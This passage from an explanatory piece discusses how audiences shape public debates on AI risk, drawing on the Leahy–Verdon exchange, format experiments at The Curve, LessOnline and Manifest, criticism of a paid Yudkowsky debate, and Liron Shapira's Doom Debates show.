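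Debating before an audience may itself be part of the problem. Leahy's company, Conjecture, had argued that public debates spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weak arguments. One person who discussed the listener's notes wrote that debates are not a good way to arrive at the truth. Another thought that people who want to form a view should read the debaters' own writings, and that debates meant to convince others make public discussion more hostile. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest*, which describes trials of different formats at three conferences, attributes part of the problem to the audience, because debaters have to think about how they look and so avoid admitting that they are wrong. Its author tried to protect speakers' status in two debates and moderated them more firmly than usual.

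The presence of an audience explains much of what the commentators saw in Verdon. If he had quickly agreed that some technologies should be banned, his followers might have taken it as a defeat. Leahy had similar reasons not to describe his own values in detail, because Verdon could have pushed them to extremes, as Leahy had done with Verdon's. If they had privately exchanged written positions before the recording, each man could have made small concessions without an audience watching.

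Safety advocates were still arguing in 2026 about whether to accept such debates. *Please be serious*, a forum post, criticised Yudkowsky for accepting 10,000 dollars to debate an anonymous man presented as the director of an AI laboratory, who interrupted, yelled and swore. The post conceded that Yudkowsky might have seemed sane by comparison, but said that agreeing to appear may have been the mistake. Liron Shapira, whose show Doom Debates hosted the event, takes the opposite view. In December 2025 he republished a 2023 argument with Verdon and other accelerationists, and said it had helped him realise that debating AI risk was his calling. He added that Verdon had been "too chicken" to debate him since. Verdon has debated Leahy and Buterin, so he does not seem to avoid debates in general, but he turned down Hendrycks and Patel, which suggests that he chooses his opponents carefully.
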